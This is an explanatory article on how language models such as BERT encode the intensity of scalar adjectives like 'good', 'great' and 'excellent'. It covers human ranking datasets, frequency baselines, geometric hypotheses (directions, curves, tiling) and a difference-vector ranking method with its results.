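# How language models represent degrees of meaning, such as "good" and "excellent"

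## Words that differ in degree, and how a model stores a word

"Good", "great" and "excellent" express approval in rising degree. Linguists call them scalar adjectives, adjectives that speakers can order by how much of a quality they express, as "warm" ranks below "hot". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and machine translation, learn such words from text and store each one as a long list of numbers. Researchers have tried to find out whether those numbers represent the order as positions along a straight line, as points on a curve, or as separate components that each respond to one stretch of the scale.

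To use "excellent" as English speakers do, a model must represent the quality the word describes (here, merit), its polarity (favourable or unfavourable), and its intensity, meaning how high a degree of the quality it expresses, at least relative to "great" and "good". The order of intensity has logical consequences, since calling a film excellent implies that it is good, but not the reverse. It is less clear whether a model also needs the distances between words, since people talk perfectly well without settling whether "great" lies halfway from "good" to "excellent". Some hand-made word lists do assign sizes. *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases*, by Cocos, Wharton and colleagues, uses one such list, SO-CAL, as one source of evidence. SO-CAL gives each adjective a whole number from −5 to 5, with "atrocious" at −5 and "unlikable" at −3.

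Most reference works don't rank words by degree. *Good, Great, Excellent* (de Melo and Bansal, 2013) points out that WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, and Roget's thesaurus both list "acceptable", "great" and "superb" as synonyms of "good", although a native speaker would rank them acceptable < good < great < superb. A word can also belong to several scales, depending on what it describes. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) gives the example of "hot", which ranks above "warm" for a drink, between "pretty" and "sexy" for a person, and above "interesting" for a topic.

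### Half-scales and shifting standards

A full scale runs from one opposite to the other, as from "horrible" to "awesome". A half-scale covers only the words on one side of neutral, and nearly all the work on adjectives uses half-scales. One good reason is that words from opposite sides often can't be compared in intensity. Nobody can say, for example, whether "freezing" is stronger than "steaming". The other is that a full scale mixes intensity with polarity. The eight words "horrible", "terrible", "awful", "bad", "good", "great", "wonderful" and "awesome" form 28 pairs, 16 of which join a negative word to a positive one. A method that could only tell favourable words from unfavourable ones would order all 16 correctly with no information about intensity.

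The point at which a word begins to apply can depend on context. In *Vagueness and Comparison*, Kennedy gives the example that the Eiffel Tower is not tall compared to the Sears Tower, though it is tall compared to most buildings. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally classify adjectives by whether their scale is open or closed and whether the standard for applying them is absolute or relative to a context. "Tall" has a relative standard and an open scale, since there is no greatest height. "Full" has an absolute standard and a closed scale, so whether a glass is full doesn't depend on the glasses around it.

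Adjectives such as "big" and "enormous" usually keep their order even when the standard for them changes with the noun. An enormous mouse is still larger than a big mouse. But a model's numbers for "big" will vary with the noun and the rest of the sentence, so a fair comparison has to hold these fixed. Garí Soler and Apidianaki therefore collected ten sentences for each half-scale and put every adjective from that half-scale into the same position in each sentence, so that only the adjective changed.

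### Three sets of human rankings

Researchers check whether a model's order is right by comparing it with a human order. Most of this work uses three English datasets.

The oldest, DEMELO, comes from de Melo and Bansal. They started from WordNet's adjective groups, in which similar words cluster around each of two direct antonyms, and split each group in half between the antonyms. Many halves still contained words that share no scale, so they split them further wherever no phrase like "good but not great" linked the words in a web-scale collection of short phrases. Two native speakers then ordered the words in a random selection of these groups. They could discard words that did not fit and give words of equal strength the same position. They agreed on 78% of pairs. Sometimes they agreed on the sequence but disagreed about which end was the strong one, as with the scale from "soft" to "hard".

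Cocos and colleagues built CROWD and describe how in their *Supplemental Material*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, first removed words that did not describe the same attribute as a target word, then sorted the rest into clusters. For each pair of words in a cluster, three workers judged whether one was less, equally or more intense than the other. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team kept only adjectives with a unanimous and consistent ranking, so CROWD is biased towards words whose order people agree on.

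The WILKINSON scales come from *A Gold Standard for Scalar Adjectives*, in which Wilkinson and Oates let informants propose the words. About 500 people saw three prompt words at a time and listed similar ones. The researchers pooled the answers, then asked 200 people to drag the words of each scale into order, without telling them which end was the top. This produced twelve full scales, with far stronger consensus on some than on others. On the study's index, where 3 is the usual threshold for consensus, the size scale scored 29.5 and the scale from "horrible" to "awesome" 18.7, while slow, quick, fast, speedy scored only 3.5. Cocos and colleagues later divided the twelve scales into 21 half-scales, such as good < great < wonderful < awesome. If a scale had a neutral word in the middle, they put it in both halves, so "warm" appears once with "freezing" and "cold" and once with "hot".

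| | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-scales | 87 | 79 | 21 |
| Word pairs | 548 | 330 | 61 |
| Half-scales that contain ties | 44% | 30% | 0% |
| New workers' agreement with the published order | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs that word frequency alone orders correctly | 57.5% | 60.6% | 75.4% |

The counts, shares of ties and frequency figures come from Garí Soler and Apidianaki, and the agreement figures come from Cocos and colleagues, who asked five new workers to judge every pair. By these figures, individual people disagree with the published order about a third of the time. The published order pools or filters several opinions, which makes it steadier than any one person's, so a method can exceed 70% without understanding English better than people do.

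Ties cause a separate difficulty. A method that assigns each word a real number will almost never give two words the same one, so it gets tied pairs wrong. Cocos and colleagues found 58 ties among 524 pairs in DEMELO and 43 among 293 in CROWD. Their pair counts are slightly lower than those in the table. On their counts, a method that never predicts a tie can reach at most 89% on DEMELO and 85% on CROWD, and a coin toss would get about 44% and 43% rather than 50%.

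### Frequency as a rival explanation

Mild adjectives tend to be more common than strong ones, probably because a strong adjective fits fewer things. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used Google's counts of words on the web and found that the mildest adjective was more frequent than the strongest in 75% of the half-scales. "Good" occurs 276 million times in those counts and "awesome" 10 million; "bad" occurs 65 million times and "horrible" 4 million. Mild words also have more dictionary senses than their strongest counterparts in 67% of the half-scales.

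This matters because a word's frequency affects the numbers that a model learns for it. A method may therefore rank words by rarity while appearing to rank them by intensity. The last row of the table shows that ranking by rarity alone orders 46 of the 61 pairs in WILKINSON correctly. A method that scores 80% there gets 49 pairs right, three more than word counts alone would give.

A method should therefore at least beat the frequency baseline, but even if it does so clearly, part of its score may still come from frequency. Harder tests would use pairs in which the stronger word is more common, where a method that relies on rarity should fail, or pairs of roughly equal frequency, where it should do no better than chance.

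### From a word to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Good" is normally one token, while a rare word such as "gargantuan" may take several. The model looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a series of layers then revise that vector. BERT-base, the smaller version of a model that Google released in 2018, uses 768 numbers per token and twelve layers.

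Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. An attention step computes something from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on the token's own vector. If *x* is the vector that enters the layer, *a* the output of the attention step and *m* the output of the feed-forward step, the vector that leaves is

*x* + *a* + *m*.

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation there. (Unlike most newer models, BERT also rescales the sum after each addition.) Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist into later ones, although later additions may cancel or obscure it. A finding about degree therefore applies to a particular layer, and many studies report only the layer that worked best.

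BERT is an encoder, which means it computes each token's activation from the words on both sides. Decoder models, which include the GPT series and most current chatbots, use only the token itself and what precedes it. In the sentence "The soup was good but not excellent," an encoder's activation for "good" can reflect the phrase "but not excellent", whereas in a decoder the contrast can affect only later tokens. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, suggest that this restriction is one reason Falcon, a decoder with seven billion parameters, did worse on adjective tasks than much smaller encoders. This is a conjecture, since the models also differ in their training data. Much of the direct evidence on adjectives comes from BERT and its relatives, and those results may not hold for decoders.

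When an adjective takes several tokens, Garí Soler and Apidianaki average the activations of the pieces, as do Lin and colleagues. Averaging is harmless for most common words. In a decoder, though, later pieces of a split word cannot influence the activation of the first, so the average includes a vector for an unfinished word. Strong adjectives are rarer and probably split more often, so averaging is another way word frequency can affect the results.

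### Measuring position along a direction

Intensity may correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed vector. One candidate is the activation of a strong word minus that of a mild one. Placing other words along a direction takes only a little arithmetic, which works the same way whether an activation has two numbers or 768.

Let the direction be *d* = (3, 4), and let the activations of three words be good = (2, 1), great = (2, 2) and excellent = (5, 1). These coordinates are invented. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so for "good" it is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself; for *d* this is √(9 + 16) = 5. From these come two measures:

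projection of *w* on *d* = (*w* · *d*) / |*d*|

cosine of *w* and *d* = (*w* · *d*) / (|*w*| |*d*|)

The projection gives the word's position along the direction. The cosine also divides by the length of the word's vector, so it depends only on the angle between the vector and the direction. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

| Word | Dot product | Projection | Cosine |
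|---|---|---|---|
| good (2, 1) | 10 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| great (2, 2) | 14 | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| excellent (5, 1) | 19 | 3.8 | 0.75 |

Projection onto *d* ranks the words good, great, excellent, from lowest to highest. Cosine ranks "excellent" lowest, because its vector is the longest of the three but makes the widest angle with *d*. The two measures can disagree whenever vectors differ in length, so a ranking depends partly on the measure used. The difference may be slight in practice. Garí Soler and Apidianaki ranked words by cosine and got highly similar results with BERT when they used the dot product instead.

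### Scoring the ranking

De Melo and Bansal define pairwise accuracy as the share of word pairs for which the predicted label (weaker, stronger or equal) matches the human one. If a method swaps the middle two words of the WILKINSON half-scale "good, great, wonderful, awesome", it gets five of the six pairs right, so its accuracy is 0.83.

Rank correlations score the same comparison from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect match). Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order and, if there are no ties, divides by the number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A corrected version adjusts the divisor for ties. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Here the lists are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, and rho is 0.8. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so tau and pairwise accuracy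 are not independent evidence. On a half-scale of two words, both correlations can only be 1 or −1, and the datasets contain many short half-scales.

All three scores depend only on the order of the words. A model could place "great" slightly above "good" and "excellent" far above both, or space them evenly, and get the same scores. The datasets therefore cannot test whether a model represents how far apart the words are in degree.

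### Information that is present and information that is used

High scores on these measures show that a researcher can decode intensity from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A vector of several hundred numbers contains many regularities that are by-products of training, and a researcher who knows how people rank the words can search for a layer and a direction that reproduce that ranking. The model's later layers may not use that direction.

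Lin and colleagues recovered the order of 96.7% of the adjective pairs in WILKINSON from BERT-base's activations. They also tested whether the model's word predictions gave a higher probability to phrases like "good but not awesome" than to the same phrases with the adjectives swapped. With their best phrase template, this held for 77.0% of pairs. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because they chose the best layer for the first figure and because the test phrases may have been rare in BERT's training text. But the two tests measure different things, and recovering the order from activations is not evidence that the model can carry out a task such as scalar implicature, the inference from "good" to "not excellent".

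To show that a model uses a supposed intensity direction, an experimenter has to intervene on it. The experimenter can shift the activation of "good" along that direction and check whether the model then treats the word as though it were "excellent". If it does, and an equally large shift in a random direction has no such effect, then the later layers respond to the intensity direction. If nothing changes, the words' order of intensity may still be decodable along that direction, but the model's behaviour with the two words must depend on something else.

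## What theory predicts about how an order is stored

A network could store the order of a scale in at least four ways, and these should give different results when researchers rank words, compare scales or change activations. Researchers who shift "good" along an intensity direction assume that the model stores intensity as a direction, which it may not.

### Four hypotheses

The simplest is a shared intensity direction, a single vector *d* that carries degree for every scale. A word's activation would then be roughly

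*c* + *t* × *d*,

where *c* is common to all the words on a scale and *t* is the word's degree. Subtracting "good" from "excellent" cancels *c* and leaves a multiple of *d*, and so does subtracting "cold" from "freezing". A direction computed from temperature words should therefore rank words for merit.

Regularities of this kind can hold for some word pairs and fail for many others. A well-known early finding was that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the problems in one collection of such analogies and under 30% in a larger one.

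If directions are instead scale-specific, each scale has its own *d*. A direction computed from "good" and "excellent" should still rank other merit words, but it should rank temperature words no better than chance. However, a direction that tracked word frequency would also transfer between scales and look like shared intensity. Low cosines between the directions of different scales are weaker evidence for scale-specific directions than they seem, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, as Lee and colleagues note about similar claims. With 768 numbers per vector, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Two noisy estimates of one shared direction could also have a low cosine.

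A curved representation would place the degrees of a scale in order along a bent path, often called a manifold. The step from "good" to "great" would point in a different direction from the step from "great" to "excellent". If the bend is gentle, the words still fall in the right order when projected onto the straight line between the two ends, so a correct ranking along one direction doesn't rule out a curve.

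Under tiling, several features each cover part of the scale. One might respond to mild approval and another to strong approval. In an extreme case, the vectors could be good = (1, 0, 0), great = (0, 1, 0) and excellent = (0, 0, 1). All three are equally far apart, so their distances don't place "great" between the other two, but projecting them onto (1, 2, 3) still ranks them correctly.

For almost any small set of words, some direction will put them in whatever order the researcher chooses. This holds whenever there are no more words than dimensions and no word's vector is a linear combination of the others. A half-scale of four words in a space of 768 dimensions easily meets these conditions. A ranking is therefore evidence about the model only if the direction comes from other words. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related point that, in image models, a linear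 classifier may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

The hypotheses can also be combined. Each scale could have its own curve, for instance, with several features spaced along it.

### Features as directions

The first two hypotheses are special cases of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. According to Lee and colleagues, cognitive scientists used the term in 1976 for the idea that people encode numbers along an imaginary line. Elhage and colleagues gave it its current meaning in 2022, and it then spread in machine learning.

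The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as directions. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week around a circle and others that place the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. The spiral is more relevant here because numbers form an ordered scale, as degrees do. The weak version is that networks represent at least some features as directions. It is hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

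Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data for each claim. For example, someone could test whether layer 8 of BERT-base represents degree linearly on the WILKINSON half-scales, but "language models store intensity as a direction" is too vague to test. The layer matters because proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, where the model turns its activation into word probabilities, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

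How the feature is defined can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player reached 99%. Degree is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean merit or intensity. Suppose a model stores merit as a signed quantity, with "terrible" at −3, "bad" at −1, "good" at 1 and "excellent" at 3. Merit is then perfectly linear, but intensity is not, because "terrible" and "excellent" are equally intense but at opposite ends of the scale. A direction from "good" to "excellent" would rank "bad" as stronger than "terrible", an error that testing only favourable words would not reveal.

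Researchers often add that distance along a direction represents intensity. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) writes that orientation defines what a concept is and magnitude along that orientation tracks its intensity. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) turns this idea into a testable prediction that the projection onto a single direction should rise steadily with the property.

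The "intensity" of a feature can mean how salient it is in the input or the degree to which the text attributes it to something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes position along a direction as reflecting salience. A long review that weighs a film's merits in every sentence and concludes that it is mediocre makes merit highly salient but attributes little of it to the film. If position along a merit direction rose with salience, it would be high for this review and might be lower for a passing remark that the film was excellent.

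A formula from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, separates the two. They write an activation as a sum over the features present,

activation = Σ *ρ* × *v*,

where *ρ* is a positive number for how strongly a feature is present and *v* is a vector of length 1. In the ordinary linear hypothesis each feature has one fixed *v*, so only *ρ* can carry degree. Modell and colleagues use a broader version in which *v* can vary within a small subspace. The model can then store degree in the orientation of *v* and leave *ρ* to indicate presence.

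### Why the length of the whole vector is a poor carrier

If distance along a direction can carry degree, it may seem that the length of the whole activation could too, with "excellent" as a longer copy of "good". Normalisation makes this unlikely. Before a layer of a modern transformer works on an activation, it rescales it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for RMSNorm, the version that most current models use. Leaving out a learned multiplier for each entry, it is

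RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / RMS(*x*),

where RMS(*x*) is the square root of the average of the squared entries. Doubling *x* doubles its RMS as well, so the result stays the same. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) both become about (1.26, 0.63), and the layer cannot tell them apart.

LayerNorm, the older version used in BERT, also subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, ..., 1) and that later steps cannot recover it. The loss seems to matter little in practice, because the same study found that the activations of trained models are already almost at right angles to that direction.

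Position along a direction can survive normalisation. Suppose an activation consists of a component of size *t* along an intensity direction and a remainder of length *B* at right angles to it. After normalisation, the component along the direction is proportional to

*t* / √(*B*² + *t*²).

This value still rises with *t*, so the order is preserved, but the spacing may not be, since the next layer in effect receives an angle. If *B* is 10, degrees of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, which are almost evenly spaced. If *B* is 1, they become 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95, and the upper two are hard to tell apart.

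Experiments also suggest that a vector's direction matters more than its length. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), scrambling the direction of one component of the residual stream changed a model's predictions far more than shrinking that component did. Length still matters somewhat, because most current models leave the residual stream itself unnormalised, so the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. Llorente-Saguer notes that activations in such models also get longer from layer to layer, so raw projections from different layers are not comparable.

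### Why comparisons might produce a line

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers an explanation for why a network that stores degrees as positions would arrange them in a straight line. The line follows from two assumptions: the network learns only which of two neighbouring items ranks higher, and training favours small weights.

Number *N* items from 0 (lowest) to *N* − 1 (highest). Item *i* has an embedding *h*(*i*), the starting vector that the network learns for it. The network reads a score *s*(*i*) by projecting the embedding onto a fixed direction *w* of length 1. Each item must outscore the one below it by at least a margin *γ*:

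*s*(*i* + 1) − *s*(*i*) ≥ *γ*.

Many arrangements satisfy this. Weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step, favours those with short embeddings. Singh therefore looks for the arrangement with the smallest total squared length, Σ |*h*(*i*)|².

To see that the embeddings fall on one line, split each into a part along *w*, whose length is the size of *s*(*i*), and a remainder *r*(*i*) at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

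|*h*(*i*)|² = *s*(*i*)² + |*r*(*i*)|².

The margins depend only on the scores, so removing every remainder reduces the total without breaking any condition. At the minimum, each embedding is therefore *s*(*i*) × *w*. All the items lie on one line, in the right order because *γ* is positive.

The spacing follows from the scores alone. Adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, and the sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero. For scores that average zero,

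Σ *s*(*i*)² = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s*(*j*) − *s*(*i*))²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with *i* below *j*. Items *i* and *j* have *j* − *i* gaps between them, so their scores differ by at least (*j* − *i*) × *γ*. Every one of these differences reaches its minimum at once if each gap is exactly *γ*. The solution is

*s*(*i*) = *γ* × (*i* − (*N* − 1)/2).

With four items and a margin of 1, the scores are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Singh proves the same result in a longer proof. One step contains a small error, but the conclusion still holds.

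The remainders vanish only because this network's only task is comparison. The activation of "excellent" must also encode its part of speech, its topic and much else, so the most the result could predict for adjectives is a straight line in the part that represents degree. The argument is also no reason to prefer a shared direction to scale-specific ones, because each word adds *s*(*i*)² to the total whichever direction its scale uses. Singh does not claim that different orders share an axis.

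### The toy experiment

Singh tested the idea on one-layer transformers with about 50,000 weights. Each input named two items from a hidden order, and the network had to predict which ranked higher. Singh trained it only on pairs of items next to each other in the order, shown both ways round, and tested it on all the other pairs. With 15 items, there are 28 ordered pairs for training and 182 for testing.

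The networks learned the distant pairs, and their embeddings of the items came to lie roughly along a line. For 15 items, position on the first principal component (the direction along which the embeddings vary most) correlated with rank at 0.96. Confidence, measured as the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers, grew with the distance in rank between the two items. Singh reports the same trends for 10 and 20 items. As the theory predicts, the embeddings never became organised this way in runs without weight decay.

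The growth in confidence is informative because a network could also answer by chaining, which means inferring that A is below C from A being below B and B being below C. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares chaining with comparing stored ranks, treating both as algorithms. If each step is a little noisy, chaining makes more errors on distant pairs because they need more steps. Comparing stored ranks makes fewer errors on these pairs because noise is less likely to reverse two ranks that are far apart. People and animals also do better on distant pairs.

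Other experiments support the general pattern. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) trained a transformer on neighbouring pairs from a chain of seven items, and it also did better on pairs that were further apart in the chain. It did especially well on pairs that included the first or last item. Cheng and Lippl (2026) point out in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that a model can get these pairs right just by learning that one item always wins and another always loses, which makes them a weak test. They therefore scored interior pairs, which include neither end item, separately when they fine-tuned four pretrained language models of one to four billion parameters on chains of nine sports teams or poker hands. In most set-ups, the models still ordered distant interior pairs better than chance.

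Singh's networks did not stay organised, though. Late in training, their accuracy on distant pairs and the linearity of their embeddings rose together and then declined. Singh reports each result at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test pairs, so 0.96 describes a network at its peak. The decline does not fit the theory well, because an arrangement that weight decay favours should persist as training continues. Singh concedes that the argument does not cover the course of training.

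### Whether the ends of the line stretch

Singh's 15 embeddings were also unevenly spaced. The middle items bunched together, and the two end items lay farther out than a straight trend would put them. Singh explains this with the minimum-norm argument. An interior item appears in two margin conditions and an end item in only one, so the end items can supposedly move outward with little increase in the norm.

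The solution is equally spaced for any number of items, and the proof does not depend on how many conditions each item appears in. Moving an end item outward increases the sum of squares more than moving any other item by the same amount, because the square of a score grows faster the farther the score is from zero. In the example with four items, moving the top one from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the sum of squares from 5 to 5.31, and the move is unnecessary because the margin was already met.

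The stretching does follow from a more realistic account of training. Networks do not train to a fixed margin. They minimise a loss that keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens, such as log(1 + *e*^(−gap)). Write *g*(*i*) for the gap between items *i* and *i* + 1, ℓ for the loss on a gap and *λ* for the strength of weight decay. The quantity to minimise is

Σ ℓ(*g*(*i*)) + *λ* Σ *s*(*i*)².

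At the minimum, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. The lowest item belongs to one gap and each interior item to two, which gives

−ℓ′(*g*(0)) + 2*λs*(0) = 0

ℓ′(*g*(*i* − 1)) − ℓ′(*g*(*i*)) + 2*λs*(*i*) = 0.

Adding the equations for items 0 to *i* cancels every slope except the last:

|ℓ′(*g*(*i*))| = 2*λ* |*s*(0) + *s*(1) + ... + *s*(*i*)|.

The scores again average zero. The running sum on the right starts with the negative scores at the bottom and grows in magnitude until the middle of the chain, where the positive scores begin to shrink it. The loss is therefore steepest for the middle gaps, and for a loss of this shape, a steep slope means a small gap. The middle gaps are small because widening one pushes half the items up and half down, which increases the weight decay penalty more than moving a single item at the end.

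For four items with that loss and *λ* = 0.05, the scores are about −1.96, −0.55, 0.55 and 1.96. The outer gaps are 1.41 and the middle gap is 1.10.

Cheng and Lippl derive an exact formula for a related case, with squared error as the loss, and it has the same shape. The score of item *j*, counted from 1 to *n*, is proportional to

sinh(((*n* + 1)/2 − *j*) × *κ*),

where sinh is a curve that is nearly straight around zero and steeper farther out. If *κ* is above zero, the gaps are smallest in the middle, and as *κ* approaches zero the spacing becomes equal. Weight decay raises *κ*. So does the extent to which the network represents a pair of items as a unit instead of as two separate items. For that second effect they give a typical value of about 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in a common type of network. With four items, this alone makes the outer gaps about 18% wider than the middle one,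 even without weight decay.

Uneven spacing in a real model would therefore not necessarily reflect uneven differences in meaning. If "awesome" lay far beyond "wonderful", that might only be because "awesome" is at the end of the scale.

### Why a scale might bend

Singh's line is the most efficient arrangement for a network that only compares. Modell and colleagues suggest why a language model might use a less efficient curve. Each layer begins with weighted sums of the entries it receives, so training should favor activations from which these sums can compute many useful things.

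Suppose "good", "great" and "excellent" sit at *z* = 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A linear readout of *z* (a weighted sum plus a constant) can't be higher for "great" than for both of the other words. If the model also stores *z*², the words sit at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a curve. The readout 4*z* − *z*² then gives 3, 4 and 3, which is highest for "great". Such a readout could be useful wherever a word implies a moderate degree but not a high one. More complicated functions of degree would need more dimensions and a curve that bends through all of them.

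Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis. The bend is not strictly necessary, because a nonlinear feed-forward step can pick out the middle of a straight line by combining two thresholds, but a curve makes the answer available sooner. The argument is compatible with Singh's because the two assume different tasks. If later layers only compare the strength of two words, anything off the line is wasted, but it may be useful if they have to pick out particular ranges of degree. Normalisation also bends the line slightly. When a layer rescales the points of a straight line that misses the origin to the same length, they fall on an arc.

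### Distance along a curve

Cosine similarity can mislead when a scale is stored along a strongly bent curve. If the curve is shaped like a horseshoe, its two ends are close together even though they are the farthest apart in degree. Modell and colleagues prove that cosine similarity can still be used to find distances on the scale by adding up small steps along the curve.

They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance *D* between any two of them, such as the years of a century and the number of years between them. They make two assumptions. First, the values correspond one to one, and continuously, to vectors of length 1. Second, for values that are close together, the cosine of their vectors depends only on the distance between the values and falls as it grows:

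cosine = *g*(*D*²), with *g*′(0) < 0,

where *g* is now a smooth function. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine. A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so *g*(0) = 1, and for a small *D* the cosine is about 1 + *g*′(0) × *D*². Substituting this gives

straight-line distance ≈ √(−2*g*′(0)) × *D*.

Every small step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the matching step on the scale. Adding the steps proves the theorem that the length of any path on the curve is √(−2*g*′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path on the scale. The theorem does not depend on the cosine between distant values, which may be unrelated to their distance.

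Modell and colleagues tried this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a decoder from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that represented the year. Position along the resulting curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the true order. But distance along the curve did not match the number of years between dates, because recent years were more spread out. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, the distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, dates within a year formed a loop on which distances matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97.

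The change to a logarithm makes sense for years, since a model from 2019 was probably trained on more text about recent ones. It also shows a limit of the theorem for degrees of meaning. Any one-dimensional curve of finite length that doesn't cross itself matches the spacing of values measured along it, so the theorem can be tested only against distances chosen in advance. Dates have calendar distances, but there is no agreed distance from "good" to "great". Modell and colleagues say that many features, such as emotions, offer no obvious starting point.

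Adjectives also provide very few points. A century has 100 closely spaced years, while many half-scales have only three or four words. Some curve fits any three points that are not on a line, so three words cannot show that a scale bends. Phrases such as "fairly good" and "very good" could fill the gaps, but their activations would also reflect the extra words.

A curve and tiling may also be the same representation. Modell and colleagues conjecture that a sparse autoencoder trained on a curve would learn a series of features that trace it. The autoencoder could then produce separate features for mild and strong praise even if the model stores one continuous scale. The table lists observations that would help distinguish the hypotheses.

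| Hypothesis | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intensity direction | A direction from some scales ranks words on unrelated scales better than frequency does, and adding it strengthens words on all of them | Directions work on held-out words from their own scale but not on other scales, or transfer disappears for words of equal frequency |
| Scale-specific directions | A direction ranks held-out words on its own scale only, and adding it changes degree on that scale only | A direction from other scales ranks the words just as well |
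| Curved representation | With many degrees on one scale, successive steps turn in a consistent way, and movement along the curve yields intermediate degrees where a straight path fails | All steps point the same way apart from noise, and one direction captures the distances as well as several do |
| Tiling | Each feature is active on one stretch of the scale and silent elsewhere, and its removal affects only that stretch | One feature is active across the whole scale and rises with degree, and its removal affects every degree |

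## Ranking adjectives along a difference vector

If a single direction represents degree for every scale, a direction computed from some scales should also rank the words on other scales. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested this in 2020 with BERT-base. Later studies of adjectives have reused their method, almost always on encoders released in 2018 and 2019.

### How the method works

Garí Soler and Apidianaki put every adjective from a half-scale into the same ten sentences. They took one set of sentences from web pages and another from photo captions, and used scores from a separate language model to keep those in which all the adjectives fitted about equally well. They then ran each sentence through BERT once with each adjective and recorded the adjective's activation at each layer.

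Next they subtracted the activation of the mildest adjective from that of the strongest, for example "pretty" from "gorgeous". Both words concern beauty and both stand in the same sentence, so the topic and the context should largely cancel and leave the difference in degree. They averaged the result over the ten sentences and then over all the scales in a dataset. For *N* scales,

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ (strongest − mildest),

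where each word stands for its average activation. To rank a new half-scale, they computed the cosine between each of its words and *d*, and took a higher cosine to mean a stronger word.

An invented example with three coordinates shows the steps. Let pretty = (−1, 1, 1) and gorgeous = (−1, 3, 2). The first coordinate is the same for both and cancels, which leaves *d* = (0, 2, 1), a vector of length 2.24. Three words from another scale can now be ranked:

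| Word | Dot product with *d* | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| great (2, 2, 1) | 5 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| excellent (2, 3, 1) | 7 | 3.74 | 0.84 |

A direction derived from two beauty words ranks three merit words correctly. However, cosines are only comparable between words on the same scale. "Pretty" has a cosine of 0.77 here, slightly above "great", but it is not the stronger word. The evaluation avoids this problem by scoring only pairs from the same half-scale.

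Garí Soler and Apidianaki always computed *d* from one dataset and tested it on another. They also left out of the calculation any scale whose mildest or strongest word appeared in the test dataset. The two datasets could still cover the same qualities, so a size scale could contribute to a vector that they tested on other size words.

### Results with BERT

They compared BERT with word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, called a static vector. The table shows each method's best pairwise accuracy when the difference vector came from a whole dataset.

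| Method | WILKINSON | CROWD | DEMELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, BERT-base | 0.934 | 0.739 | 0.646 |
| Difference vector, word2vec | 0.803 | 0.657 | 0.633 |
| Rarer word ranked stronger | 0.754 | 0.606 | 0.575 |
| Word with fewer dictionary senses ranked stronger | 0.721 | 0.658 | 0.493 |
| Earlier method of Cocos and colleagues | 0.754 | 0.639 | 0.653 |

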